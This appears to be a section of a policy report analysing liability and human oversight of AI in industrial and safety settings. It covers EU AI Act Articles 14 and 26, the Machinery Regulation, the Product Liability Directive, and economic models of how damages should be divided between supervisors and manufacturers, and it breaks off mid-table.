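Testing is a poor substitute for checking the logic. As with operators, it would take 299 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than one time in 100. Software can run through that many simulated emergencies in an afternoon, but the result is only as reliable as the simulator. Retraining the network could also change its behaviour, so the company would have to repeat the tests.

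The sensible arrangement is to let the learning system control the plant within fixed limits and to keep a simple, separate shutdown system that the learning system cannot alter. Improving the controller does not justify weakening this protection. IEC 61511 does not let designers assume that an ordinary control system will have a dangerous failure less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), however good its record.

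A learning controller can also weaken the operator layer indirectly, by leaving the operator less time to respond. Suppose it increases output by running the reactor closer to its temperature limit, so that the operator has seven minutes to respond instead of 15. The designers can then no longer count the operator as a layer of protection, and the release in the earlier example becomes ten times as likely. If the new controller also fails once a year instead of once every ten years, the release becomes 100 times as likely, or once a century. A company should therefore redo the whole analysis when it installs such a system. In the EU, the Machinery Regulation will add requirements for safety functions that use machine learning.

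### Dividing liability among operator, vendor and integrator

An industrial AI system usually involves at least three companies, each of which can blame the others when something goes wrong. The operator, here meaning the company that runs the plant, buys the system. A vendor trains the software, and an integrator connects it to the plant's sensors and controls.

*Liability Allocation in Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Shaik, 2026) describes a robotic arm that injured a worker at a German car plant in 2024 after misjudging the position of a part. Six parties denied liability, including an insurer whose policy excluded "autonomous decision-making errors", and the claim took 14 months to resolve. The abstract does not identify the plant or a court, so the case is more useful as an illustration than as evidence of how often this happens.

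Shaik proposes dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm, who could have foreseen it, and who knew about limitations that the others did not. These principles are reasonable, but they can point to different parties. The plant's owner could have put a guard around the robot, while only the vendor may have known that the camera worked poorly with reflective parts. Unless the contract specifies how much weight each principle gets, the parties would end up arguing about the weighting.

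A proposal for oil, gas and geothermal drilling is more specific. Hnatushenko, Khomenko and colleagues, in *Governance, Accountability, and Regulatory Compliance of AI-Driven Autonomous Drilling Control Systems*, give each company its own duties:

| Company | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Operator | Set pressure and other limits that the AI cannot exceed, provide an emergency stop and plan what to do if the AI cannot cope |
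| Vendor | Use representative training data, test the system across its operating conditions and make sure that small sensor errors do not cause erratic behaviour |
| Integrator | Detect faulty or falsified sensor readings, and make changes between human and automatic control clear |

If the system caused harm while working within its documented operating conditions, the law would presume the vendor or integrator liable. If it caused harm outside those conditions, the law would presume the operator liable, for failing to intervene or for using the system there at all. Either side could try to prove otherwise. This resembles the UK's approach to self-driving cars, in which a company is responsible for the driving while an authorised feature is on.

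The main difficulty is that a drilling crew cannot see the rock. A driver can usually tell whether a car is on a motorway, but the crew may discover only after a blowout that the underground pressure was outside the permitted range. The operator would then be presumed liable for conditions it could not have recognised. Vendors would also have a reason to define the operating conditions as narrowly as possible. A fairer rule would make liability depend on whether the operator knew, or should have known from the available readings, that the system was outside its range.

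Existing contracts do not deal with this well. Drilling companies and their customers commonly agree that each will pay for injuries to its own staff and damage to its own equipment, whoever was at fault. This avoids lawsuits between companies that both have people and machinery at the well. A software vendor may have neither, so it would risk very little under the same terms. Hnatushenko and colleagues note that the industry's standard contracts are written for a human driller and have no clauses on automatic operation. They recommend compulsory insurance for vendors, with premiums that reflect the quality of the training data.

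They also want a "black box" that records what the AI measured, what it did, which alternatives it rejected and when a person overrode it. Regulators could inspect the record even if the vendor considered it a trade secret. To save space, the system would keep only the last 60 seconds unless something unusual happened.

Sixty seconds is too short because, as the proposal points out, a bad drilling decision can take hours to show its effects. By the time the well collapsed, the system would have deleted the decision that caused it. Storage should not be an obstacle. A system that makes five decisions a second makes about 13 million in a month, and at 10 kilobytes each they would fit into 130 gigabytes, far less than the petabytes (millions of gigabytes) that Hnatushenko and colleagues estimate for a complete record. Even if detailed vibration data made each record ten times larger, a company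 could store the whole month on one ordinary disk. Contracts should require the company to keep the full record and give all three companies and any injured worker access to it.

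## European Union law: the duty to design for and staff human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include safety systems in water and electricity networks and many AI medical devices. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must assign people who are able to do so. The Act came into force in August 2024, but these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

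To see how the duties fit together, suppose a software company sells a water company an AI system that monitors the pressure in a city's pipes. When the pressure drops sharply, dirty groundwater can enter through cracks, so the system closes valves to isolate the affected zone. The software company is the provider and the water company is the deployer. An operator in the water company's control room supervises the system and can reopen the valves or switch the system off.

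### Article 14: what the provider must build

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight must aim to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It is foreseeable that an operator will gradually stop checking a reliable system, so a provider that assumed constant attention, as Boeing assumed a four-second response, would struggle to show that it had complied.

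The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Building a display that detects frozen sensors takes the provider far more work than writing an instruction to check every sensor each morning. The Act requires the measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not generally require the provider to prefer built-in measures.

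The system must enable its supervisors to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". One is to understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice problems. If the pressure software was trained on data from modern plastic pipes and performs worse on old iron ones, the operators need to know that. They also need a display that reveals sensor faults, because a sensor stuck at its last reading looks the same as steady pressure.

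Supervisors must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is the weakest of the five requirements, because even trained people can follow wrong advice, as the doctors in the Pakistani trial did. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, the software company can put a reminder on the screen, but the water company decides whether one operator must watch three other systems at the same time.

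Third, supervisors must be able to interpret the output correctly. Suppose the system detects 95% of dangerous pressure drops and gives a false report in 1% of normal hours. If a zone has a dangerous drop in one hour out of 2,000, the system will produce about 21 false reports for every real one. An operator who takes "95% detection" to mean that a report is 95% likely to be true will greatly overestimate the danger when a report comes in. The provider could prevent this by showing how often similar reports have turned out to be real.

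Supervisors must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output in any particular situation. They must also be able to intervene, or stop the system in a way that leaves it in a safe state. If software controlling a water network stops after closing only half the valves around a zone, a hospital may lose its supply while dirty water still gets in. The provider therefore has to determine which valve positions are safe and ensure that the system reaches them when someone stops it.

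Article 14 sets a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before the deployer acts on it. This rule has exceptions for policing and border control. For a water network, the deployer decides how many supervisors to use.

### Article 26: what the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". At the water company, that means an operator who understands the network, has practised with the software and may override it without a manager's approval.

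"Support" may be the most useful word in this duty, because it could cover fatigue, workload and staffing, which the provider can't control. But the Act does not set a minimum crew, a maximum alarm rate or a schedule of drills, and it leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, so an EU inspector would have to argue about what support was "necessary". The American pipeline rules, by contrast, require a workload measurement at least once a year.

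The July 2026 amendments did not change this duty, although they weakened a separate one on "AI literacy". Providers and deployers of any AI system must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A water company could not use the looser rule to defend putting an incompetent supervisor in charge of a high-risk system.

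Deployers must monitor the system's operation. If they have reason to think it may endanger people even when used according to its instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. A water company can safely suspend the software's use only if its operators can still run the network without it. Meeting this duty safely therefore requires operators to have practice in manual control, though Article 26 does not mention it.

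After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must tell workers and their representatives before it introduces the system, and keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months.

Suppose a frozen sensor keeps the pressure system from reacting to a real drop, and contaminated water makes 40 people ill. Who broke the Act depends on why nobody corrected the mistake.

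| What investigators find | Who probably broke the Act |
|---|---|
| The screen gave no sign that the sensor had stopped updating | The provider, because operators could not detect the fault |
| The instructions required regular sensor checks, and the water company skipped them | The deployer |
| The screen showed a warning, but the operator had never had any training on the system | The deployer |
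| The operator saw the problem but needed a manager's permission to override the software | The deployer, for not giving the operator enough authority |
| The same fault had occurred three times that month, and the water company took no action | The deployer, for failing to report the risk and suspend the system |
| A trained, rested and well-supported operator was watching television | Possibly nobody |

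In the last case, the Act places no duty on the operator personally, though the operator could still be dismissed, or prosecuted under national law. In Tempe, by contrast, only the safety driver was convicted. Providers and deployers that break these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A patient with an automated insulin pump therefore has no duties under Article 26, but may also have no employer or clinic that is required to train and support them in supervising the pump each day. The patient has to rely on what the manufacturer built into the pump and on what the clinic chooses to teach.

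### Which infrastructure systems count as high-risk

The Act treats AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity as high-risk. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May, this applies only if the organisation using the system has also been designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary, *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). If a city's water company has this status and a small rural supplier does not, the same software would fall into this high-risk category only in the city. A failure could hurt the rural supplier's customers just as badly, though it would affect fewer people.

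The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, also narrowed the definition of a "safety component". A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or quality control do not qualify. However, any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component. A valve controller that could contaminate the water if it malfunctioned is therefore covered, even if its provider calls it an efficiency tool.

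The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* are harder to reconcile, because two of them could easily fit the same product but classify it differently. In one, software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown. In the other, similar software is not high-risk if it flags anomalies for a human operator to check, because it merely enriches the operator's decision.

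The second example is also circular, because having a person check the software becomes a reason to exempt it from the rules meant to ensure that the person can check it properly. A tired operator who has learned to trust the anomaly detector might miss a fault that it fails to flag, and neither the provider nor the deployer would have a duty under Articles 14 and 26 to prevent this.

Another draft example concerns software that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that bad forecasts could affect grid stability and the electricity supply, but would exempt the software because it considers the link to harm too indirect. That is reasonable if separate protection would prevent a blackout. Otherwise, the exemption is hard to reconcile with the amended law, because a blackout can endanger people who depend on medical equipment at home. The Commission drafted these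 examples before the amendments became law and should revise them.

### The new dates and the systems left out

The amending regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for postponing the duties. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as those in water and electricity networks. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

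Many older systems will be exempt from these duties. The Act will apply to a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. According to the regulation's introductory text, selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. If the software company sells its first pressure system in November 2027, it could sell an identical one in 2032 without complying with Article 14, and the buyer would not have to comply with Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some publicly owned water suppliers, lose this exemption on 2 August 2030.

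This exemption spares companies from having to replace equipment that works. But infrastructure can last for decades, so exempt systems may stay in use for that long. The exemption also gives providers a reason to rush a product out before the deadline and then avoid redesigning it, even if a better display would make it safer. Frequent software updates may limit these problems, since a large enough change would bring the system under the Act.

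The Act reaches the technologies in this report's earlier cases in different ways.

| Use of AI | Which rules apply | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety components in water and electricity networks | The AI Act, for both provider and deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need outside assessment | The AI Act alongside medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety functions in machinery | The Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027, with further AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
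| Safety components in cars and aircraft | Vehicle and aviation law | As the EU updates each set of rules |

A hospital that uses high-risk software to read mammograms will be a deployer and will have to give its radiologists the support they need for oversight. Cutting reading times too far could therefore become a breach of the Act as well as a malpractice risk. The Commission can limit some of the providers' duties, including those in Article 14, where other product laws offer equal protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify these cases. It cannot use this power to limit the hospital's duties under Article 26.

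Most of the Act has never applied to cars and aircraft. When the EU writes AI rules for them, it must take into account the Act's design requirements, including human oversight. The 2026 amendments extended this obligation to more parts of aviation law. Those requirements do not include Article 26, so the Act would not directly require a company like Uber to give its test drivers enough support, even though that duty would have been relevant in Tempe.

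### Machinery gets its own rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers equipment such as industrial robots, presses and driverless warehouse vehicles. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. Some of its supervision rules are more concrete than the AI Act's.

Where relevant, a mobile machine that drives itself must have a supervisory function that sends information to a person at a distance. The function must give that person a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and position, and alert them when a dangerous situation needs their intervention. They can remotely start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position, but only when they can see its surroundings, directly or through a camera, and its protective devices are working. The machine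 must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is off.

With alerts, the supervisor doesn't have to spot every problem unprompted, and the machine can't run if the connection fails. But the manufacturer still has to predict which situations are dangerous. The rule also doesn't limit how many machines one person supervises, so a warehouse could assign 50 vehicles to someone who can handle only 10.

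The regulation also covers control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour, a term aimed at machine learning. These systems must stay within their defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Data on the decisions of safety software must be available for a year, twice as long as the AI Act's minimum for logs. A manufacturer of a safety component that uses self-evolving machine learning must have an independent body assess the component. The provider of the water company's pressure system, by contrast, can assess its own compliance with the AI Act, even though a failure there could injure far more people.

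The AI Act was originally going to cover machinery as well. The July 2026 amendments moved machinery to its own regime to avoid overlapping rules, and the Commission must now add the AI Act's main design requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and will also require manufacturers to keep logs, monitor products after sale and report serious incidents.

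The list of duties to carry over leaves out Article 26 of the AI Act. EU workplace-safety law still requires a factory owner to assess risks and train workers, but it does not specifically require the owner to give someone the competence, authority and support to override an AI system. The Commission promises a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, but this will be true more of the machine's design than of its staffing.

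### Who pays under the Product Liability Directive

Regulatory fines do not compensate victims, but the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, gives injured people a strict liability claim against the manufacturer of a defective product. It covers products marketed after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The 1985 directive it replaces will still cover older products.

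The new directive clearly covers software. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the directive treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. They can be liable for a bad update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety, as long as the software remains under their control. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. Only individuals can claim, for death, injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data. The people who drank contaminated water could therefore sue the software company under the directive, but the water company would need to recover its own losses through its contract.

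The directive makes a defect and its link to the damage easier to prove in several ways:

- Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
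- If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

Manufacturers can rebut each of these presumptions. Claimants could use the second to rely on Article 14 in court, because a display that hid frozen sensors might breach the AI Act and so give the court a reason to presume a defect. But they cannot rely on a breach of Article 14 until it applies, and it may never apply to systems that keep their exemption as older models.

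Records are another weak point, because the water company may delete its logs after six months, while an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The directive's disclosure rule covers evidence held by the defendant, so a claimant who sues the software company when only the water company has the logs needs another way to get them under national law, and they may already be gone. Deployers should keep the records of any serious malfunction for at least as long as someone can sue over it.

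### When a supervisor or victim was also at fault

The directive treats a careless supervisor differently than the Florida rule in *Benavides* does. If a defect and a third party's action or omission both caused the harm, the manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same. It can fall only if the injured person, or someone for whom they are responsible, was also at fault.

Suppose a resident suffers €100,000 of losses from contaminated water, and the defect in the software and the operator's inattention contributed equally. The software company owes the resident the full €100,000. It can then try to recover €50,000 from the water company if national law allows. If the resident had ignored a clear warning not to drink the water, and a court put 20% of the fault on them, the software company might owe €80,000. Under the same rule of full liability, Tesla would have owed the victims in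 Key Largo all of the $129 million in compensatory damages, instead of 33%.

Victims benefit because they do not have to sue several parties or bear the risk that one of them cannot pay. Manufacturers also gain less from blaming the supervisor in the victim's lawsuit, though they will still want to blame the supervisor in any later dispute over contributions. The rule gives much less protection when the supervisor is also the victim. A patient who slept through an insulin pump's alarm could still have their compensation reduced or refused.

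The Product Liability Directive does not cover a deployer's failure to train its supervisors or provide enough of them. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have made those cases easier to prove. It would have let courts presume that a deployer's failure to use or monitor an AI system according to the instructions caused the system's output. Claimants would still have had to prove the failure and that the output led to their damage.

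In 2025 the Commission withdrew the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A resident who blames the water company's poor staffing must therefore rely on national negligence law, which varies between countries. A breach of Article 26 may be useful evidence, but the resident may also have to prove that a trained operator would have noticed the frozen sensor in time, which is hard to do when no trained operator was there.

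### Can anyone verify that oversight works?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms that governments use in areas such as criminal justice and welfare. He found that people are largely unable to do what the policies ask of them. He also argued that the policies give officials an excuse to adopt flawed algorithms, since they can blame any error on the person who was supposed to catch it.

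Green proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that a government agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works before using it. The public could then review and reject the plan. The American nuclear regulator treats proposals for smaller reactor crews in a similar way, though Green was writing about public decisions, which raise questions of legitimacy as well as safety.

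His criticism applies less strongly to the AI Act than to a law that relies on a human reviewer alone. The Act has separate requirements for risk management, data, accuracy and robustness, and Article 14 treats oversight as particularly important for risks that remain after a provider has met those requirements. A water company's supervisor also gets better feedback than an official who decides whether to release a prisoner. If an operator wrongly overrides the software, the mistake may show in the pressure readings within minutes, whereas the official may never learn what would have happened under a different decision.

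Defenders of oversight reply that it can work if the law specifies the right conditions. Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed four in a 2024 paper, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. The supervisor needs enough power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to do the job, and intentions that fit the role. Articles 14 and 26 cover power and information fairly well but are much vaguer about self-control, which suffers when shifts are long and failures are rare. The experiments on monitoring support the defenders' view, since breaks and practice improved people's performance, but they also show that a duty to pay attention achieves little without such measures.

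Markus Langer and colleagues argue in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) that traditional compliance tests do not easily cover requirements like Article 14's. They contrast checklists, which are cheap but may miss ineffective oversight, with experiments that test whether people catch errors. Experiments cost more, and their results depend on the setting. One operator on a night shift may struggle to supervise a system that ten rested engineers supervise well in a laboratory. A software update or a change of staff can also make an earlier test out of date.

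A checklist for the pressure system would confirm that there was a stop button, a training course and a page about automation bias. In an experiment, testers would put the water company's own operators in a simulator with the software running and insert faults that the software failed to detect, some during a busy shift. The testers would measure how many faults the operators noticed and how many they corrected before contaminated water would have reached anyone.

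Large companies can afford such tests, though they are hardly trivial. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 80% of faults caught, testers would need about 82 faults with the old display and another 82 with the new one. With 20 operators, that is about eight faults each. The real number would be higher, because results from the same operator tend to be similar, and people who face eight faults in a week soon learn to look for them. Such a test is therefore better at comparing two displays than at predicting how many faults operators will catch in ordinary work.

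It would make sense to require experiments when a missed error could seriously injure people and there is no independent safeguard. For lower risks, a checklist and regular incident reviews may be enough. The provider should test the basic design, since every deployer will use it and none can redesign the screen. Each deployer should test its own staffing, because the provider cannot know how a deployer will run its night shift.

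The draft European standard EN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU has officially published a reference to such a standard, a system that meets it is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. They were still developing the rest.

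Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has written a guide to Article 14, but following it does not create the same presumption. Laux and Ruschemeier want the European standards to draw on research into automation bias and to hold deployers as well as providers to account. If EN 18229-1 instead lets a provider comply by documenting its warnings and buttons, inspectors will struggle to object to a system whose supervisors routinely miss its errors. The standard should require evidence from tests with realistic users and deliberately wrong outputs, at least where people's safety depends on someone noticing errors.

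## How liability rules change the care that supervisors and manufacturers take

Liability rules can divide damages by fault, as the jury did in *Benavides*, or make the manufacturer pay in full, as the EU's new directive does. The choice also affects how much care companies and drivers take, because those who expect to pay for accidents have more reason to prevent them. Economists who study accident law compare rules by the precautions they encourage and the harm that remains.

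### The Learned Hand test

In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it and L is the resulting loss. Most precautions only reduce a risk, so the useful comparison is between B and the reduction in expected loss (probability multiplied by loss). Suppose a camera costs $200 per car and cuts the chance of a $1 million crash over the car's life from 0.05% to 0.02%. It prevents $300 of expected loss, so leaving it out is negligent.

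In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin applies the Hand formula to people who supervise AI. If software finds tumours from patterns that no human eye can see, the burden of checking it is effectively infinite, and a doctor who fails to check is arguably not negligent. This could protect supervisors from impossible demands, but courts seldom have reliable figures for the burden of a precaution, the probability of harm or the size of the loss. The formula also covers only one precaution at a time, whereas the value of a supervisor's attention depends on the precautions the manufacturer has already taken.

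### Two parties who can each take care

In the standard economic model, two parties choose how much money or effort to put into care, and the law determines who bears the expected loss. Suppose a manufacturer can add a camera that detects a distracted driver and slows the car, and the driver, who supervises the automation, can stay attentive.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected loss | Total |
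|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Supervisor only | 15 | 70 | 85 |
| Manufacturer only | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Both | 45 | 30 | 75 |

Each precaution passes the Hand test when considered separately, but monitoring alone has the lowest total cost. Once the camera is installed, attention costs 15 and prevents only another 10 of expected loss.

If the supervisor pays for all accidents, the manufacturer gains nothing by spending 30 on monitoring, so it doesn't. The supervisor spends 15 on attention to save 30 in accident costs, and the total cost is 85.

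Splitting damages 67/33 between the supervisor and the manufacturer, as in *Benavides*, produces the same result. If the supervisor is attentive, monitoring would save the manufacturer 33% of 40, or 13.2, which is less than monitoring costs. Attention saves the supervisor 67% of 30, or 20.1, which is more than attention costs. The manufacturer now pays part of the damages but still leaves out the camera, and the total is again 85.

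If the manufacturer is liable for all accident losses, it spends 30 on monitoring to save 60. The supervisor has no financial reason to pay attention, and the total cost is 70.

With these figures, the outcome changes when the manufacturer's share passes 50%. But jurors set the shares according to blame, and they may tend to blame the person. In experiments reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people shifted responsibility onto the human member of a human-AI team, although nothing in the scenario gave them a reason to.

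### Why dividing the loss can leave both parties careless

Each party pays the full cost of its own care but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose attention costs 18 instead of 15, and the manufacturer bears 45% of the loss. Monitoring would cost the manufacturer 30 but save it only 27, and attention would cost the supervisor 18 but save them only 16.5. Neither acts, so the total cost is 100, even though either precaution would have lowered it.

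The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in 1982. As *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarises it, if nobody can observe effort and the shares must add up to the whole, then generally no way of dividing the result will lead everyone to choose the best level of effort. A solution has to remove one of those conditions. The law can remove the first by examining what each party did, as negligence rules do, or the second by making the parties' payments add up to more than the loss.

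The problem also disappears if one company designs the car, employs the safety driver and pays the full loss from every accident. That company would choose monitoring alone, because this gives it the lowest cost, 70. Uber was close to this position in Tempe, but it may have underestimated the risk or expected to pay less than the full loss.

### When attention is the better precaution

Now suppose that attention alone cuts the expected loss from 100 to 20, attention and monitoring together cut it to 10, and everything else stays the same. Attention alone now has the lowest total cost, at 15 + 20 = 35.

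Supervisor liability produces this result, because the supervisor spends 15 to save 80. The 67/33 split does equally well, since the supervisor still saves 67% of 80, which is far more than 15. Manufacturer liability now does worse, because the supervisor has no reason to pay attention. The manufacturer therefore adds monitoring, and the total is 70.

The best liability rule therefore depends on how much the supervisor's attention helps. The first set of figures is closer to highly reliable automation, because people struggle to keep watching for rare failures. The second might suit a driver who steers by hand and uses only a lane-departure warning.

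### Negligence, strict liability and other rules

The table applies several rules to both versions of the example.

| Rule | When monitoring works better | When attention works better |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor pays for everything | 85 | 35 |
| Supervisor pays 67%, manufacturer 33% | 85 | 35 |
| Manufacturer pays for everything | 70 | 70 |
| Negligence, if the court requires the right precaution | 70 | 35 |
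| Manufacturer pays unless the supervisor was inattentive | 75 | 35 |
| Regulator requires monitoring, and the supervisor pays for accidents | 70 | 55 |

A negligence rule works best in both versions because it creates a sharp threshold. A manufacturer must pay the whole loss if it should have added monitoring and didn't, so it prefers to spend 30 on monitoring. But the court has to know which precaution to require. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that safeguards people can easily get around are an unreasonable design when sturdier ones are feasible. A steering-wheel sensor that an orange can fool would be an example.

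Strict liability leaves the manufacturer to compare the costs, which it usually knows better than a judge does, but it may also lead the supervisor to stop taking care.

Punitive damages can correct a manufacturer's share of liability that is too small. If they triple what the manufacturer pays under the 67/33 split, monitoring saves it 39.6 instead of 13.2, so it adds the camera. Total cost falls from 85 to 70, not counting the additional damages, which only move money between parties. But if attention works better and damages are ten times the manufacturer's share, the manufacturer spends 30 on monitoring to save 33, and total cost rises from 35 to 55.

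Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, find a similar benefit in a model of semi-autonomous products. Making a company pay more in damages than the harm it caused can stop the company from giving a product too much autonomy, even when the higher damages also discourage research. Tesla's critics could use this result to defend large awards, though the model does not establish how large any particular award should be.

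Compulsory insurance helps when the person responsible can't pay. Suppose the expected loss of $100 is a 0.1% chance of a $100,000 accident, and the supervisor has only $20,000. Attention then saves the supervisor about $6 instead of $30, which is less than the $15 it costs. Insurance pays the victim in full, but with a flat premium the supervisor still saves nothing by watching. It restores the incentive only if the premium depends on behaviour. For example, an insurer with data from the camera could charge attentive drivers $70 and inattentive drivers $100.

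*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that insurance usually weakens care more when it covers harm to others than when it covers harm to the policyholder, because people who might be injured themselves always have some reason to be careful. A remote operator, who would not be hurt in a crash, therefore needs other incentives to be careful more than a driver in the car does.

A regulator can require monitoring before anyone is hurt, and the requirement works even if victims never sue. But if the regulator chooses the wrong precaution, every manufacturer has to pay for it. In a later version of their paper, Chen and Hua find that regulation can do better than liability against extreme risks whose damages a company could not realistically pay in full.

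### Making the manufacturer pay for what remains

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a rule like the fifth one in the table. A negligent operator or victim bears the loss, and the manufacturer pays if neither was negligent, even if the product had no defect. They call this "manufacturer residual liability". Their model calculates expected accident costs as

(w × z ÷ r) × p × L

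where w is how much the operator uses the robot, z is how active potential victims are, r is the manufacturer's spending on research, p is the probability of an accident given everyone's care, and L is the loss.

Suppose w × z × p × L is 10,000. If the manufacturer spends 100 on research, expected accident costs are also 100, and the total of 200 is the lowest possible. A manufacturer that bore only a third of accident costs would spend about 58 on research, and the total would rise to about 231. Full residual liability gives it a reason to spend 100.

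Careful operators pay nothing for accidents under this rule, so they may use the robot too much. Guerra and colleagues suggest that manufacturers charge by use, for example per mile. They also expect manufacturers to install equipment that records operators' carelessness. Such records would help courts, but manufacturers would have less reason to preserve evidence of their own systems' mistakes.

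The model assumes that operators can meet the standard of care and will do so to avoid liability. The rule can fail badly if supervisors cannot stay attentive. In the first version of the invented example, an inattentive supervisor would bear the whole loss, so the manufacturer would leave out monitoring. The total would then be 100, the worst possible result. A court that applies this rule should therefore require only the attention that people can realistically maintain.

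### Fully automated cars and damages paid to the state

Once cars need no supervisor, the law no longer has to encourage drivers to pay attention, but it still affects how safe a car people buy and how far they travel. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, considers an accident in which two people, A and B, each lose $25,000, for a total loss of $50,000.

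If each must compensate the other, A pays B $25,000 and receives $25,000, so A ends up $25,000 worse off, as if there were no liability. Making the manufacturers liable changes little, because they pass the expected cost on to their customers, who receive compensation for their own losses. In either case, A treats a $50,000 accident as costing $25,000, and so travels too much and buys too little safety.

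Shavell proposes that the manufacturers pay damages to the state. Car owner A then bears a $25,000 loss and pays another $25,000 through the price of the car and a mileage fee, and so takes the full $50,000 into account.

One objection is that victims would need their own insurance to get compensation. Guerra and colleagues add that victims would have little reason to sue. The argument is also much weaker for pedestrians, because when a car kills a pedestrian and its passengers are unhurt, ordinary manufacturer liability already makes the manufacturer bear nearly the whole loss.

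Other models support more conventional rules. *Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) finds that when human-driven and fully automated cars share the road, strict liability for both drivers and manufacturers does better than negligence. It leads to more efficient research spending and encourages people to switch to automated cars.

### When buyers understand the risk

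The invented example leaves out the price of the car. Under supervisor liability, monitoring would reduce the supervisor's costs from 85 to 40. A well-informed buyer would therefore pay up to 45 more for a car with the camera, and the manufacturer would profit from adding the camera at any extra charge above 30. The total cost would then be 70, even though the manufacturer would pay no damages.

This does not hold if buyers are overconfident. A buyer who thinks accidents are a fifth as likely as they really are would value monitoring at 12 and attention at 6. They would choose neither, and the total would be 100. It also does not hold for employees such as Rafaela Vasquez, who did not choose the car.

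In *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) reach a similar conclusion about software that advises a person, such as a diagnostic tool. Making users fully liable is best when they judge the software's accuracy correctly. If they overestimate it, shifting some liability to the manufacturer can improve both the software and the users' effort, though not in every case.

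*Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) presents an earlier model that is closer to a supervised car. It assumes that users of a more autonomous system are needed less often, but are less attentive when they are needed and so cause more harm. In the paper's numerical example, a quarter of users don't realise this. The table gives the results if the manufacturer sets a price low enough for everyone to buy.

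| Autonomy | How often the user must intervene | Total cost to society | Profit if users are liable | Profit if the manufacturer is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
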